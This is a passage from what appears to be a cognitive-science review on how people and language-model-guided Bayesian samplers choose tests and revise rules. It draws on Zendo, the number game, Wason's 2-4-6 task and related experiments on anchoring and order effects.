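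These results come from the same 30 players, so they do not show whether the match would hold for new people or new rules. They do allow the Zendo model to be compared with models of list functions and number concepts that use the same kind of sampler. The researchers write that the Zendo model required little engineering specific to the game, but some of its settings differ from those in the other tasks. It has separate noise levels for scenes inside and outside a rule, while the other two models use a single error rate. It also penalises long rules more gently than the number-rule model does. The steeper kind of penalty was rejected in the 2024 study as far too harsh for Zendo.

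### What the fits leave untested

The Zendo fits compare how accurately models and people judge whether scenes obey a rule, after all the tests are over. The R² of 0.57 comes from 20 averages of four scenes each. When the 80 scenes are compared separately, *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* gives an R² of 0.35 for the fuzzy sampler, 0.13 for the language model alone and 0.01 for the fuzzy batch method. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because only 30 people judged each scene and chance alone moves the human percentages by about 9 points.

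None of these comparisons tests anchoring or garden paths. Bramley and colleagues asked for a rule only at the end of each game, so there is no earlier guess to compare it with. Each player also built different scenes, so no two groups saw the same evidence in different orders. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' evidence for anchoring comes from the number game. Fränken and colleagues found anchored revisions in a similar task, but in a separate experiment that the Zendo fits do not use.

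The fits also don't show whether the model chooses the same tests as people. The sampler built its own scenes, so it judged the final eight after seeing different evidence than the players had seen. The 2018 models, by contrast, were compared with people on the players' own evidence. A more demanding test of the sampler would be to give it one player's eight scenes in the order the player saw them and predict that player's answers. A researcher could then shuffle the scenes and check whether the predictions got worse. If they did, the player's answers would depend on the order of the evidence in the way the sampler predicts.

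Bramley and colleagues also collected the players' written guesses but did not analyse them. Comparing those guesses with the sampler's rules would show whether the two match. Accuracy on eight scenes cannot establish this, because someone who believes "there's a red" will judge many scenes correctly when the true rule is "a red is the largest piece".

### Good labels and wrong rules

A newer version of the game, in *Playing ZendoWorld* (July 2026), separates the two abilities. It uses pictures of three-dimensional blocks, wedges and pyramids. The player starts with one scene that obeys the rule and one that breaks it, then builds a scene and predicts its label. A correct prediction earns a guess at the rule. After a wrong guess, the player sees a scene that disproves it. The game ends when the player finds the rule or has used up 30 examples.

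The researchers recruited 19 people from their own institution, who played 60 games in total, covering six rules. Computer players attempted the same six rules and 22 others. One computer player was an adapted LLM-SMC-S that held 25 fuzzy rules and used the same average noise levels as in Zendo. The researchers ran it with four language models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Player | Games won | Scenes labelled correctly |
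|---|---|---|
| People (six rules) | 73% | 54% |
| Adapted LLM-SMC-S | 14–27% | 76–81% |
| Language model alone | 8–36% | 36–53% |
| Program search with a built-in language for the rules | 92% | 71% |

People labelled scenes much less accurately than the sampler but found the rule far more often. The win rates aren't directly comparable, because people played only six of the 28 rules. On those six, the sampler won only games with simple counting rules, whereas people won at least half their games for every type of rule.

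The sampler may label scenes accurately partly because it chooses poor tests. A player learns most from a scene whose label they can't predict, so someone who always chose such scenes would be right about half the time. People's 54 per cent is therefore compatible with good testing. The sampler could be right more often by testing scenes whose labels it could already predict. In a version with written descriptions instead of pictures, more than a quarter of its tests with the two GPT models exactly repeated an earlier scene.

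Written descriptions raised the sampler's share of wins with only one of the four language models, so seeing the pictures was not its main difficulty. When the sampler revises a rule, the prompt contains that rule and the latest scene, which makes it hard to find a rule that combines several conditions. *Playing ZendoWorld* suggests joining existing rules with "and" or "or" and including more of the earlier scenes. The researchers also added 72 games to the original 28 and ran the players that rely on a language model on all 100, using the other two models, Gemma and Qwen. None of these players solved a rule that joined conditions with "and" or "or".

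The human results are less certain than the percentages make them look. Participants were unpaid and played one to six games each, with four playing only once, and their success varied widely. The study is still evidence against assuming that people and models hold the same beliefs when they label equally accurately.

On average, people's guesses in ZendoWorld also fitted only about 90 per cent of the scenes they had already seen, although the hidden rules had no exceptions. Players may have accepted fuzzy rules, as the Zendo model assumes, or failed to check a guess against every scene. Asking players to mark the scenes their guess did not explain would help tell these possibilities apart.

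## Do people choose their tests as the models do?

A Zendo player can build almost any scene but would learn nothing from many of them. The language-model-guided sampler chooses scenes by expected information gain, the average change in the posterior that a learner expects from a test.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a learner in the number game knows that 30 belongs to the concept and considers four rules equally likely: "multiples of 3", "multiples of 10", "numbers from 20 to 40" and "multiples of 3 from 20 to 40". The learner can pick any other number and ask whether it belongs. Singling out one of the four rules takes two yes-or-no answers, so the learner starts with two bits of uncertainty.

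| Number tested | Rules that predict yes | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | multiples of 3; multiples of 10 | 1 bit |
| 33 | all except multiples of 10 | 0.81 bits |
| 32 | numbers from 20 to 40 | 0.81 bits |
| 7 | none | 0 |

Asking about 60 splits the rules two and two. Either answer leaves two rules and one bit of uncertainty, so the test gains one bit. Asking about 33 splits them three to one. Three times in four the answer is yes, which leaves three rules and gains only 0.42 bits. One time in four it is no, which leaves one rule and gains the full two bits. The average is

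¾ × 0.42 + ¼ × 2 ≈ 0.81

Noise makes every test worth less. With the average noise levels of the fuzzy Zendo rules, a two-and-two split yields only about 0.30 bits.

Nobody can do this calculation over every possible rule. Piriyakulkij and colleagues do it over the distinct rules currently in their model, and only for a short list of tests that a language model generates. An early guess can therefore determine which evidence the learner looks for.

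Suppose the learner has thought of only the two rules that stop at 40. Both predict no for 60, so that test looks worthless even though it is the best in the table, and 32 looks ideal. If the true rule is "multiples of 3", the learner asks about 32, gets a no and is left with "multiples of 3 from 20 to 40". With only one rule left, no test seems worth making, so the learner never asks about 60. The early guesses have kept the learner from finding the right rule, though not through an order effect.

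### Two, four, six

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, put people in much the same position. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and learned whether each set fitted. They announced the rule when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

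Six students got the rule right the first time. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong rule was "numbers that increase by two".

| | Right first time (6 students) | Wrong first time (22 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sets tried before announcing | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Sets that conflicted with the student's reasons, for each set that agreed | 1.79 | 0.24 |

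Fifteen of the 22 students had not tried a single set that conflicted with a reason they had given. For 18 of them, the reason for their first set became at least part of the rule they announced. When Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in more than half the cases, although some may have been testing another feature, such as the order of the numbers. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One said first that the middle number was the mean of the other two, then that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two. The students had a written record of every set and result, so they had not simply forgotten the evidence.

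Starting with a narrow rule was reasonable. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, 96 sets of three increase by two each time, and 161,700 increase by any amounts. Wason chose 2, 4, 6 to mislead, but if he had picked it at random from the sets that fitted his rule, it would have been nearly 1,700 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one.

The students' tests could also have been good ones for the rules they had in mind. A student who thinks "consecutive even numbers" and "increasing by two" are equally likely gains a full bit by trying 7, 9, 11. But that test cannot distinguish "increasing by two" from "increasing", because it fits both. Many students may therefore have failed because they didn't think of the broader rule, not because they avoided evidence against the narrow one.

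### Testing what you expect to be true

Psychologists have often cited Wason's result as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead describe the students' behaviour as a positive test strategy, in which people test cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Such a test can still prove a guess wrong, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule. The next table shows this for the guess "increasing by two".

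| True rule | Can a set that fits the guess prove it wrong? | Can a set that doesn't fit the guess prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | no | yes (2, 4, 7) |
| Three even numbers | yes (1, 3, 5) | yes (4, 6, 2) |
| Consecutive even numbers | yes (1, 3, 5) | no |
| Increasing by two | no | no |

Wason's students faced the case in the first row, where positive tests never contradict the guess. In the third-row case, a student who tried only sets that didn't fit the guess would have been misled just as badly.

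Learners do not know which row they are in, but they may know roughly how common the property is. Suppose 10 of 100 numbers belong to a concept and the learner's guess also covers 10 numbers, five of them correctly. Testing a number inside the guess proves the guess wrong half the time. Testing a number outside it proves the guess wrong only about 6 per cent of the time, because only five of those 90 numbers belong to the concept. In general, if the guess and the rule each cover a share *p* of the cases, a test inside the guess is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to prove it wrong as a test outside it. Positive tests are therefore better whenever the property belongs to a minority of cases.

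Klayman and Ha argue that this is the usual situation in life and science. A doctor who wants to know whether certain risk factors predict schizophrenia, which affects less than 1 per cent of people, will learn more by examining people who have the risk factors than by examining people who don't. In Wason's task, the property is fairly rare, since about one set in six is increasing. But they assume that the guess and the rule cover about the same number of sets, and the guess "increasing by two" covers a tiny fraction of the sets that the rule covers.

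Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task in which the experimenter sorted every set into one of two named categories, DAX and MED, instead of saying whether it fit the rule. People tested their guess about each category with sets they expected to belong to it, and were much better at finding the rule. Naming both categories gave people a second hypothesis, and positive tests of it exposed errors in the first, even though people were no keener to prove themselves wrong.

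A learner may test a guess to try to prove it wrong, or to minimize the chance of ending up with the wrong hypothesis. In the model from *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), the evidence that best serves the second aim also carries the most information. When the learner has only a few samples to choose from, the two aims can require different evidence.

### When informative tests backfire

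Positive testing might have another advantage if a learner has trouble coming up with hypotheses. Chari and Pattanaik argue this from their simulated number-game learner, whose candidate rules came from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The learner discarded any rule that did not fit the answers so far. It then chose the next number from 0 to 100 by information gain, by picking a number that fitted its best current rule, or at random. The table gives the number of tests it needed, up to a limit of 50.

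| True rule | Random test | Positive test | Most informative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | not found | 8 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Digits add up to less than 8 | not found | not found | 43 |
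| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 41 | not found | 31 |

The learner found neither of two further rules, such as "one less than a prime", by any method.

Choosing the most informative test led to the slowest learning for the four simple rules, but was at least as fast as the alternatives for the others. Chari and Pattanaik explain the slow cases by noting that an informative test eliminates many of the learner's current rules, and that the language model often failed to write usable replacements after a borderline case. Positive tests eliminate fewer rules and keep the learner to cases where the language model makes sensible suggestions.

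The random tests undermine this explanation. They were chosen without regard to what the language model could handle, yet they did at least as well as positive tests on every rule in the table. The results are therefore evidence against choosing tests by information gain for simple rules, but they do not show that positive testing helps. The table also has only one number for each rule and method, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

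One run shows how a learner with few hypotheses can get stuck. The true rule was "multiples of 4". The learner tested 64 and 32, got a yes to both, and put almost all its credence on "powers of 2". It then tested 22 and 77, which neither rule covers. The expected information from any test was probably close to zero by then, so these choices were close to arbitrary. The learner returned to the right rule, which had been its first guess, only when it tested 36.

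Part of this mistake comes from scoring the rules with the size principle. Each yes for a power of two favours "powers of 2" over "multiples of 4" by about 3.7 to 1 (7 numbers against 26), but the principle does not apply here because the learner picked 64 and 32 itself. The positive tester also favoured "powers of 2" at first, but by luck its first test was 1. Of the seven powers of two, only 1 and 2 would have exposed the error, because the others are multiples of 4.

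Chari and Pattanaik did not test people, but they suggest that if human imagination is limited in a similar way to the language model's, people may test what they expect to be true in order to stay with ideas they can handle. The magic-egg experiments give this some support, because people who first saw the hard, informative examples wrote elaborate guesses and mostly missed the simple rule. However, those people did not choose their examples. An experimenter could ask people to write down a rule after a borderline test and after a safe one, then compare how simple the rules are and how well they fit. If the borderline tests don't lead to worse rules, the explanation fails for people, though it could still hold for the language model.

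### Children with too many ideas

Children are a natural comparison because they seem to come up with ideas more freely than adults do. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults*, Bramley and Xu (2023) asked 54 children, about nine years old on average, and 50 adults to find several hidden causal rules by running their own tests. The children built more elaborate tests and wrote much more complex guesses. Their ideas were more varied than the adults', but they found simple explanations less reliably.

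Bramley and Xu attribute this to children putting ideas together in a less finely tuned way than adults do. The children's elaborate tests may also have contributed. A successful test with one red block leaves the learner only a few features to consider, whereas far more rules, including many complicated ones, could explain a successful test with five different blocks. Comparing children with adults can't separate these causes, but giving each group the other's tests would help.

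*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* tests a model of children's choices more directly. A hundred children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. The number on the right key matched the number of shapes on the box. The researchers planted an early guess by first showing the children a video in which a teacher said that keys match boxes by colour, which was true only of the red box. Two thirds of the children opened all five boxes, but only 15 per cent then used the true rule to choose keys for new boxes.

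The researchers' model holds a small set of hypotheses about which key opens which box and tries the combination with the highest expected information gain. Children often retried combinations that had failed, so the model also takes into account that the right key sometimes failed. Suppose a learner thinks a key has an even chance of being right, and the right key works half the time. After one failure, the chance that the key is right is one in three, and trying it again is still expected to give 0.32 bits of information. If the right key always worked, a second try would give no information.

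The full model could also generate new assignments of keys to boxes. It described the children's progress and final rules better than versions without one or both of these features. It ended with the true rule in about 20 per cent of its runs. The versions that could not generate assignments always ended with the true rule, because it was on their starting list.

The researchers then used the model to predict each child's next attempt from the child's earlier ones. The ability to invent assignments still improved its predictions, but allowing for unreliable keys no longer made a reliable difference.

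These results don't establish that children seek information. The researchers show that random search fits the children's choices badly, but all four versions of their model choose by information gain. A child who tries the key they believe will open the box is using a positive test, but that is also the quickest way to open the box, as the children had been told to do. A version of the model that always tries the most promising key would be a fairer comparison than random search. The task would also be a fairer test if the boxes opened only after the child had finished testing.

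In the study's other version, a language model writes the hypotheses. This version always began with the colour rule, whereas 21 of the children tried something else first. After a few failures it examined the boxes systematically, while 30 children never picked up a box to count its shapes. The researchers caution against treating this version as a model of how children think.

### The same evidence, seen from the outside

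If a test is useful because of the hypotheses a learner holds, it should be less useful to someone with different hypotheses. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared learners who saw identical evidence. Their task used a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms". Depending on the rule, the machine turned on with any one nexiom or only with all of them together.

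The 306 adults formed three equal groups. Active learners chose which combinations to test and when to stop. Each observer watched one active learner's tests and results. Each "passive proposer" suggested tests but saw the results of an active learner's tests instead. Half of each group had the "all" rule, which adults usually find harder.

| Group ("all" rule) | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right kind of rule |
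|---|---|---|
| Active learners | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Passive proposers | 12% | 57% |

An exact Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion from watching a test as from running it. The gap between 69 and 45 per cent is about two and a half standard errors, so people probably do not learn that way. The gap in choosing the rule is small enough to be due to chance. Samiei and colleagues suggest that active learners benefit because they can test the hypotheses they are considering, which agrees with the idea that people hold only a few hypotheses. But active learners may also have paid closer attention, and they stopped when they felt ready, while observers had to stop when someone else did.

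The passive proposers' failure is weak evidence that learners need to see the results of their own tests. They may have thought the results they saw came from the tests they had suggested. If so, they were reasoning from false evidence, and even an exact Bayesian learner would have gone wrong.

The order of people's tests suggests which hypotheses they were considering. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two kinds of rule, which makes 32 hypotheses. If all 32 are equally likely, the best first test is to put two objects on the machine, which is worth almost exactly 1 bit, compared with 0.86 for one object. A learner who assumes that a single nexiom is always enough has only 16 hypotheses, and the best first test is then one object, which is worth 1 bit, compared with 0.81 for two.

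Adults tended to start with one object and only gradually moved to two. These were good choices for someone who had not considered the "all" rule, and the researchers had not yet told them about the two kinds of rule.

Testing objects one at a time can account for much of the extra difficulty of the "all" rule. Suppose a learner tests each of the four objects alone. If any single nexiom turns on the machine, those four tests identify the nexioms. If the machine needs two nexioms together, it stays off in all four tests, and the learner still has 11 possible sets to distinguish. On average, people made 6.4 tests under the "any" rule and 9.6 under the "all" rule.

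Four tests can identify the nexioms under either rule. Under the "any" rule, a learner can test each object alone. Under the "all" rule, a learner can put three objects on the machine and leave out a different one each time. If the machine stays off, the missing object is a nexiom. Samiei and colleagues say that the "all" rule needs more tests because its evidence is more ambiguous, but the difficulty depends on which tests a learner tries first.

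People also stopped too soon. The 34 of 51 active learners who found both the objects and the "all" rule had made 11.2 tests on average. The overall average was 9.6, so the other 17 had made only about six. Similarly, in Wason's study, students who announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than half as many sets as those who got it right. People who consider few hypotheses would be likely to stop early, because a learner with only one hypothesis left has no reason to go on testing. But paid volunteers might also stop early because they are in a hurry.

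Six language models did the same task. With the "all" rule, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the complete answer in 22 of 24 games, and the other five models each found it in between 1 and 15. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models explore less efficiently than people, but they compared the models with six top-performing people, who needed 8.5 tests. GPT-5 made 10.4 tests in its successful games, slightly fewer than the average successful person. Every model did worse with the "all" rule than with the "any" rule. Since the two problems are mirror images, the models seem to share people's expectation that one cause is enough.

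### Who should propose the experiments?

In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, the language-model-guided sampler uses a language model to suggest tests as well as rules. It prompts the language model for scenes that would support or contradict each current rule, then builds the scene with the highest expected information gain. The paper compares this method in Zendo with letting the language model choose the scene by itself and with building scenes at random using a hand-written generator. Scores are out of 8, and guessing scores 4.

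| How the sampler chose its scenes | Fuzzy rules | Exact rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| Random generator | 5.03 | 5.84 |
| Highest information gain | 5.35 | 6.55 |

The language model chose worse scenes than the random generator did, and its suggestions were no better than the generator's. With exact rules and ten suggestions to choose from, the sampler scored 6.55 with either source. With only one suggestion, it scored 5.73 with the language model and 5.84 with the generator. The improvement with ten suggestions came from having more of them and choosing by information gain.

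The researchers designed the random generator to build sensible scenes, so its tests were not purely random. The language model was also from 2024, and GPT-5's success with the nexiom machine suggests that later models may choose better tests. Still, the result shows that proposing rules and choosing tests are separate abilities, since the same kind of language model that supplied useful rules in Zendo could not identify the experiment that would best distinguish them.

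Piriyakulkij and colleagues also used their model as a shopping assistant that asks a customer questions. It chose more informative questions and found the preferred product more often than language models did alone. These results show how useful the questions were, but not whether people would ask them.

The missing comparison is between the scenes that players built and the scenes the sampler would have built next. A researcher could give the sampler the evidence a player had at some point, then calculate the information gain of the scene the player built next. If players seek information that distinguishes among a few rules, their scenes should have a higher information gain under the sampler's rules than random scenes do. If they use positive tests, most of their scenes should fit the rule they currently believe, even when those scenes provide little information.

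Telling the two strategies apart requires knowing what players believed before each test, which the Zendo experiment did not record. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a suitable procedure to look for confirmation bias in language models. It adapts Wason's task and the machine task so that the model alternates between a guess and a test for 45 turns. With people, writing down a guess before every test might itself make them hold on to it. Comparing them with a second group that wrote down a guess only at the end would show how much difference that makes.

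## Could another mechanism produce the same effects?

If writing down a guess makes people hold on to it, anchoring could appear even in people who can easily keep many hypotheses in mind. People's beliefs about where the examples come from, and their habits of attention, can also make their final answer depend on the order of the evidence. Attributing these effects to a shortage of particles therefore requires a prediction that the other explanations do not make.

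### When the order is itself evidence

A learner who thinks the rule being learned may change can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still reach conclusions that depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the learner with the two bags of marbles believes that, after each draw, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches to the other bag. The table gives the learner's credence that the last of the six marbles came from bag B.

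| Learner | Reds first | Blues first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, same bag throughout | 94% | 94% |
| Exact, bag may change | 95% | 27% |
| Ten particles, same bag throughout | 44% | 94% |

The learner who allows for a change in the rule gives more weight to the latest marbles, while the ten-particle learner keeps a guess based on the earliest ones. A belief that the rule may change can therefore explain why some people favour recent evidence, but not why people keep an early guess.

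To produce anchoring, an exact learner has to trust early examples more than later ones. It might do so because it believes that teachers start with clear cases, or that whoever supplies the examples gets careless. Suppose a learner in the number game weighs "numbers from 20 to 40" against "multiples of 3 from 20 to 40", with equal priors and the size principle. It believes that one in 1,000 of the first three numbers is a stray, but one in 20 after that. If 31 comes second, the range ends with 87 per cent of the credence. If 31 comes sixth, the multiples of 3 end with 89 per cent. This learner reproduces both halves of the human result without dropping any hypothesis.

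The effect of memory load counts against this explanation, because memorising three numbers strengthened anchoring in the late order but should not change what people believe about the source of the examples. A direct test would have participants watch the experimenter shuffle the examples. The order effect should then disappear if it came from believing that the order meant something, and stay the same if it came from having too few particles.

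People's understanding of a task can also affect the results in ways the experimenter did not plan. *Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) re-examined the finding that adults interpret a new word more narrowly after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. Other researchers had found the opposite when the pictures appeared one at a time, and attributed this to memory and perception. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 online participants each, varying the timing of the pictures, the order of the questions and two other details. Only the order of the questions reliably predicted the size of the effect, which was large (1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations) when people answered the one-picture questions first, but vanished or slightly reversed when the three-picture questions came first.

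Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three examples did not treat the next single picture as the only evidence. Using the earlier examples is sound reasoning if the word is the same both times. But the results were much the same when the word was different, which suggests that people were also drawing conclusions about what the experimenter wanted. The two groups had seen different evidence when they answered the one-picture question, so this isn't an order effect in the strict sense, though it shows that learners may count different evidence than the experimenter does.

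The prior can also depend on order, as does the one that Teng and colleagues fitted to people's reports of clusters of dots. Suppose that every extra cluster halves the tendency to start another, and that the second dot is equally likely to join the first or start a new cluster. Before the learner considers where the dots lie, there is a 17 per cent chance that the first two share a cluster and the third is alone, and a 20 per cent chance that the first is alone and the next two share a cluster. Under the standard prior, both chances are 17 per cent.

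Leaving all the dots on the screen would help separate the effect of this prior from that of the model's single particle. People could then regroup the earlier dots, which should weaken an order effect due to lost groupings but not one built into the prior.

### Attention and highlighting

Psychologists who study how people learn from cues have found an order effect called highlighting. Suppose a trainee doctor first sees patients with a fever and a rash, who all have disease E. Later, the trainee also sees patients with a fever and a cough, who all have disease L. By the end, the trainee has seen equal numbers of patients with each disease. People tend to choose E, the disease they learned early, for a patient with only a fever, but L for a patient with a rash and a cough.

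Exact updating with a fixed rule predicts neither preference. If we swap the rash with the cough and E with L, the totals stay the same, so a learner with no initial preference should be undecided in both cases.

John Kruschke attributes highlighting to attention. By the time the patients with coughs arrive, the trainee already associates fever with E, so fever leads to mistakes. The trainee shifts attention to the cough and forms a strong link between the cough and L. In *Locally Bayesian Learning with Applications to Retrospective Revaluation and Highlighting* (2006), Kruschke turned this into a model with two parts, one that learns which cues to attend to and one that learns what the attended cues predict. After each patient, the model

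1. finds the pattern of attention that would best have predicted the disease, given its current beliefs;
2. updates the attention part by Bayes' rule, as if that pattern were an observation;
3. updates the prediction part by Bayes' rule, using the attended cues and the disease.

Each part applies Bayes' rule to its input. But the attention part receives only the best pattern instead of a full distribution, and which pattern is best depends on the model's probabilities at the time, so the order of the patients affects the result.

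The same idea could explain the number game. People who see 31 early start attending to how close together the numbers are. They may then fail to notice that 24, 21, 36 and 39 are all multiples of 3, even if they could easily hold both rules in mind.

A learner with only one hypothesis can show highlighting, so highlighting alone does not rule out a shortage of hypotheses. Suppose half of the trainees decide early that fever means E, and the other half decide that a rash means E. When the patients with coughs arrive, the first group has to add an exception, that a cough means L. These trainees choose E for fever alone and L for a rash with a cough. The second group can add the rule that a cough means L without treating it as an exception, and must guess in both test cases. Across both groups, 75 per cent choose E for fever alone and 75 per cent choose L for a rash with a cough.

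Sanborn and Silva (2013) also connected the two explanations in *Constraining Bridges between Levels of Analysis*, showing that a learner who approximates the posterior as closely as possible, but has to store its beliefs about the two parts separately, produces the same order effects without rapid shifts of attention. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in what people's approximation to Bayes' rule leaves out.

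Kruschke and others found that people's eye movements fit the attention account. This is only moderate evidence, since a person who holds the rule "a cough means L" also has reason to look at the cough. A better test would be to teach people a new concept based on multiples. If early examples change what people attend to, those who saw 31 early should learn the new concept more slowly. Running short of particles for the first concept gives no reason to expect this delay.

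### Being asked for a guess

In most experiments on anchoring in concept learning, participants state their beliefs repeatedly. They make a prediction after every number, write a rule halfway through the magic eggs task, or redraw a causal diagram after every test. Stating a guess might commit people to it, or give them something easy to repeat.

Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that the causal-diagram experiments make two strong assumptions, that each diagram showed what people believed at that moment and that repeatedly drawing diagrams did not change how they learned. People who had to redraw the whole diagram each time changed slightly more links than people who could see their previous diagram and leave it unchanged. This may be partly because redrawing a link makes people reconsider it, so asking for guesses could reduce anchoring as well as increase it.

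Bramley and colleagues describe a study by Hogarth and Einhorn which shows that the timing of a question can affect how people estimate an average. When people gave a new estimate after each number, they behaved as if they kept one value and moved it part of the way toward each new number. When they answered only at the end, they behaved more as if they had stored some of the numbers and averaged them. For example, someone who starts with the first number and moves halfway toward each later one ends at 22.5 for the sequence 10, 20, 30 and at 17.5 for the reverse. Someone who remembers all three numbers answers 20 in either order. Bramley and colleagues argue that step-by-step questions are closer to everyday life, where people use their causal beliefs while they are still learning. They may be right, but a model fitted to such data describes how people learn when they are repeatedly asked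 what they think.

Commitment to a stated guess can't be the whole explanation. Readers of garden-path sentences don't state a guess partway through, yet some still keep the misreading. In the number game, people with and without the memory load made predictions equally often, yet the load changed the answers in the late order. Commitment could still account for part of these effects, and an experimenter could measure that part by asking half of the participants for predictions only after the last example. If people repeat a guess out of laziness, larger rewards should weaken the effect, but evidence from other tasks gives little reason to expect much change. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) cites several studies in which judgment biases persisted, sometimes slightly weaker, when the stakes rose by orders of magnitude.

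### Networks trained on people's choices

Neural networks can predict people's choices without explicitly representing any hypotheses. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected more than 10 million choices by 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, turned them into text, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model, on that text. The added parameters equal 0.15 per cent of the original network's.

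For participants left out of the training data, Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64 per cent to the choices they actually made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available. It also did well on a familiar task with a new cover story, on choices among three options after training only on choices among two, or more than three, and on logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

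Such a network need not give the same answer when the examples are reordered. If people in the training data favour early evidence, the network can learn to predict that they will. Centaur could therefore show anchoring without holding a sample of rules. But none of the tests just described compares two orders of the same evidence, so we cannot tell from them whether it shows anchoring.

The way the researchers measured most of these fits is also a problem for studying anchoring. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes the text of their earlier choices, so someone who tends to repeat themselves is easy to predict, whatever the reason for the repetition. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested how much of the fit remains without the task, using the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four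 when the instructions were removed or replaced with an order always to answer "J". Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two.

The researchers conclude that Centaur relies on superficial regularities, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers. But it predicted better with the original text than under any of these changes, so it also uses information about the task. A model of anchoring has to explain, among other things, why people tend to repeat their answers. A model that fits the data because it is given a person's earlier answers and predicts more of the same would not explain that.

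Simulation is a harder test, because the network is given its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in three tasks. In one, a choice between two uncertain options, it earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes further simulations and concludes that Centaur's own behaviour diverges from people's, even though it predicts their individual choices well.

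Critics also dispute what a good fit would mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur correctly predicted people's choices in economic games 64 per cent of the time, and an artificial player's choices 35 per cent of the time. That does not answer the objection, because they had trained Centaur on people and not on the artificial player. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether reproducing behaviour is evidence that the network works as people do.

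A more practical defence is that a network that predicts people well can help researchers find theories, even if it isn't a theory itself. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), an automated researcher built on Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories from 50 experiments on people simulated by Centaur. The human researchers then tested those theories on ten experiments with real people and reported that such theories can carry over to humans. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) recommends continually checking any simulator against new human data.

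For order effects, Centaur is therefore more useful as a benchmark than as a rival theory. If it predicted the size of an order effect much better than a sampler did, the sampler would be missing something, but the comparison would not identify what was missing.

A network can also learn to approximate Bayes' rule without any human data through metalearning, which means training on many small learning problems until it can answer a new one in a single pass. Piriyakulkij and colleagues regard metalearning as a complement to their own sampler. They think it suits fast judgments that people can't put into words, while the sampler suits slower reasoning about rules that people can state. An order effect in a metalearned network would come from imperfect training, so more time to think would not reduce it.

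### Is the order effect in the language model?

The sampler of Piriyakulkij and colleagues uses a neural network, a language model, to propose rules, and that model might be sensitive to the order of examples before any particle disappears. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same few worked examples in a prompt could move a language model's accuracy from near the best results of the time to chance. Their models were older than GPT-4 and their tasks were different, but the finding is a good reason to check the sampler's language model for order effects.

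Piriyakulkij and colleagues report no such check. They report their batch method for the list functions but not for the number game. A simple check would be to run it on the two orders of the number game. The method carries no particles forward, so any remaining order effect would come from the proposals. Another check would keep the sampler unchanged but shuffle the earlier numbers each time they appear in the prompt. If the order effect remains, the order of the numbers in the prompt did not cause it.

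The language model's training text may also have included the experiments. Thaker and colleagues published their number sequences in 2017, years before GPT-4, along with the rules that people inferred from them. A model trained on these results could suggest "numbers around 30" for the early order by reproducing the published answer. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report no check for this either.

Related studies have partly checked for memorisation. Ellis invented two concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", and tested them on 16 new participants, using a prior fitted to the older data. The method correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two groups of examples. It predicted four groups for the second, and people needed three. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* includes a similar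 check with a new Zendo rule, that most of the blocks are red. No answers to these problems had been published, so the language models could not have memorised them. Both checks support the claim that the method learns concepts at about the human rate, but neither varied the order of the examples, so they don't test the anchoring result.

A new version of the number game would be easy to make. The numbers 44, 45, 48, 52, 40, 56 and 60 are all from 40 to 60, and all except 45 are multiples of 4. Moving 45 from second place to sixth would repeat the original experiment with numbers for which no published study reports people's answers.

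### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

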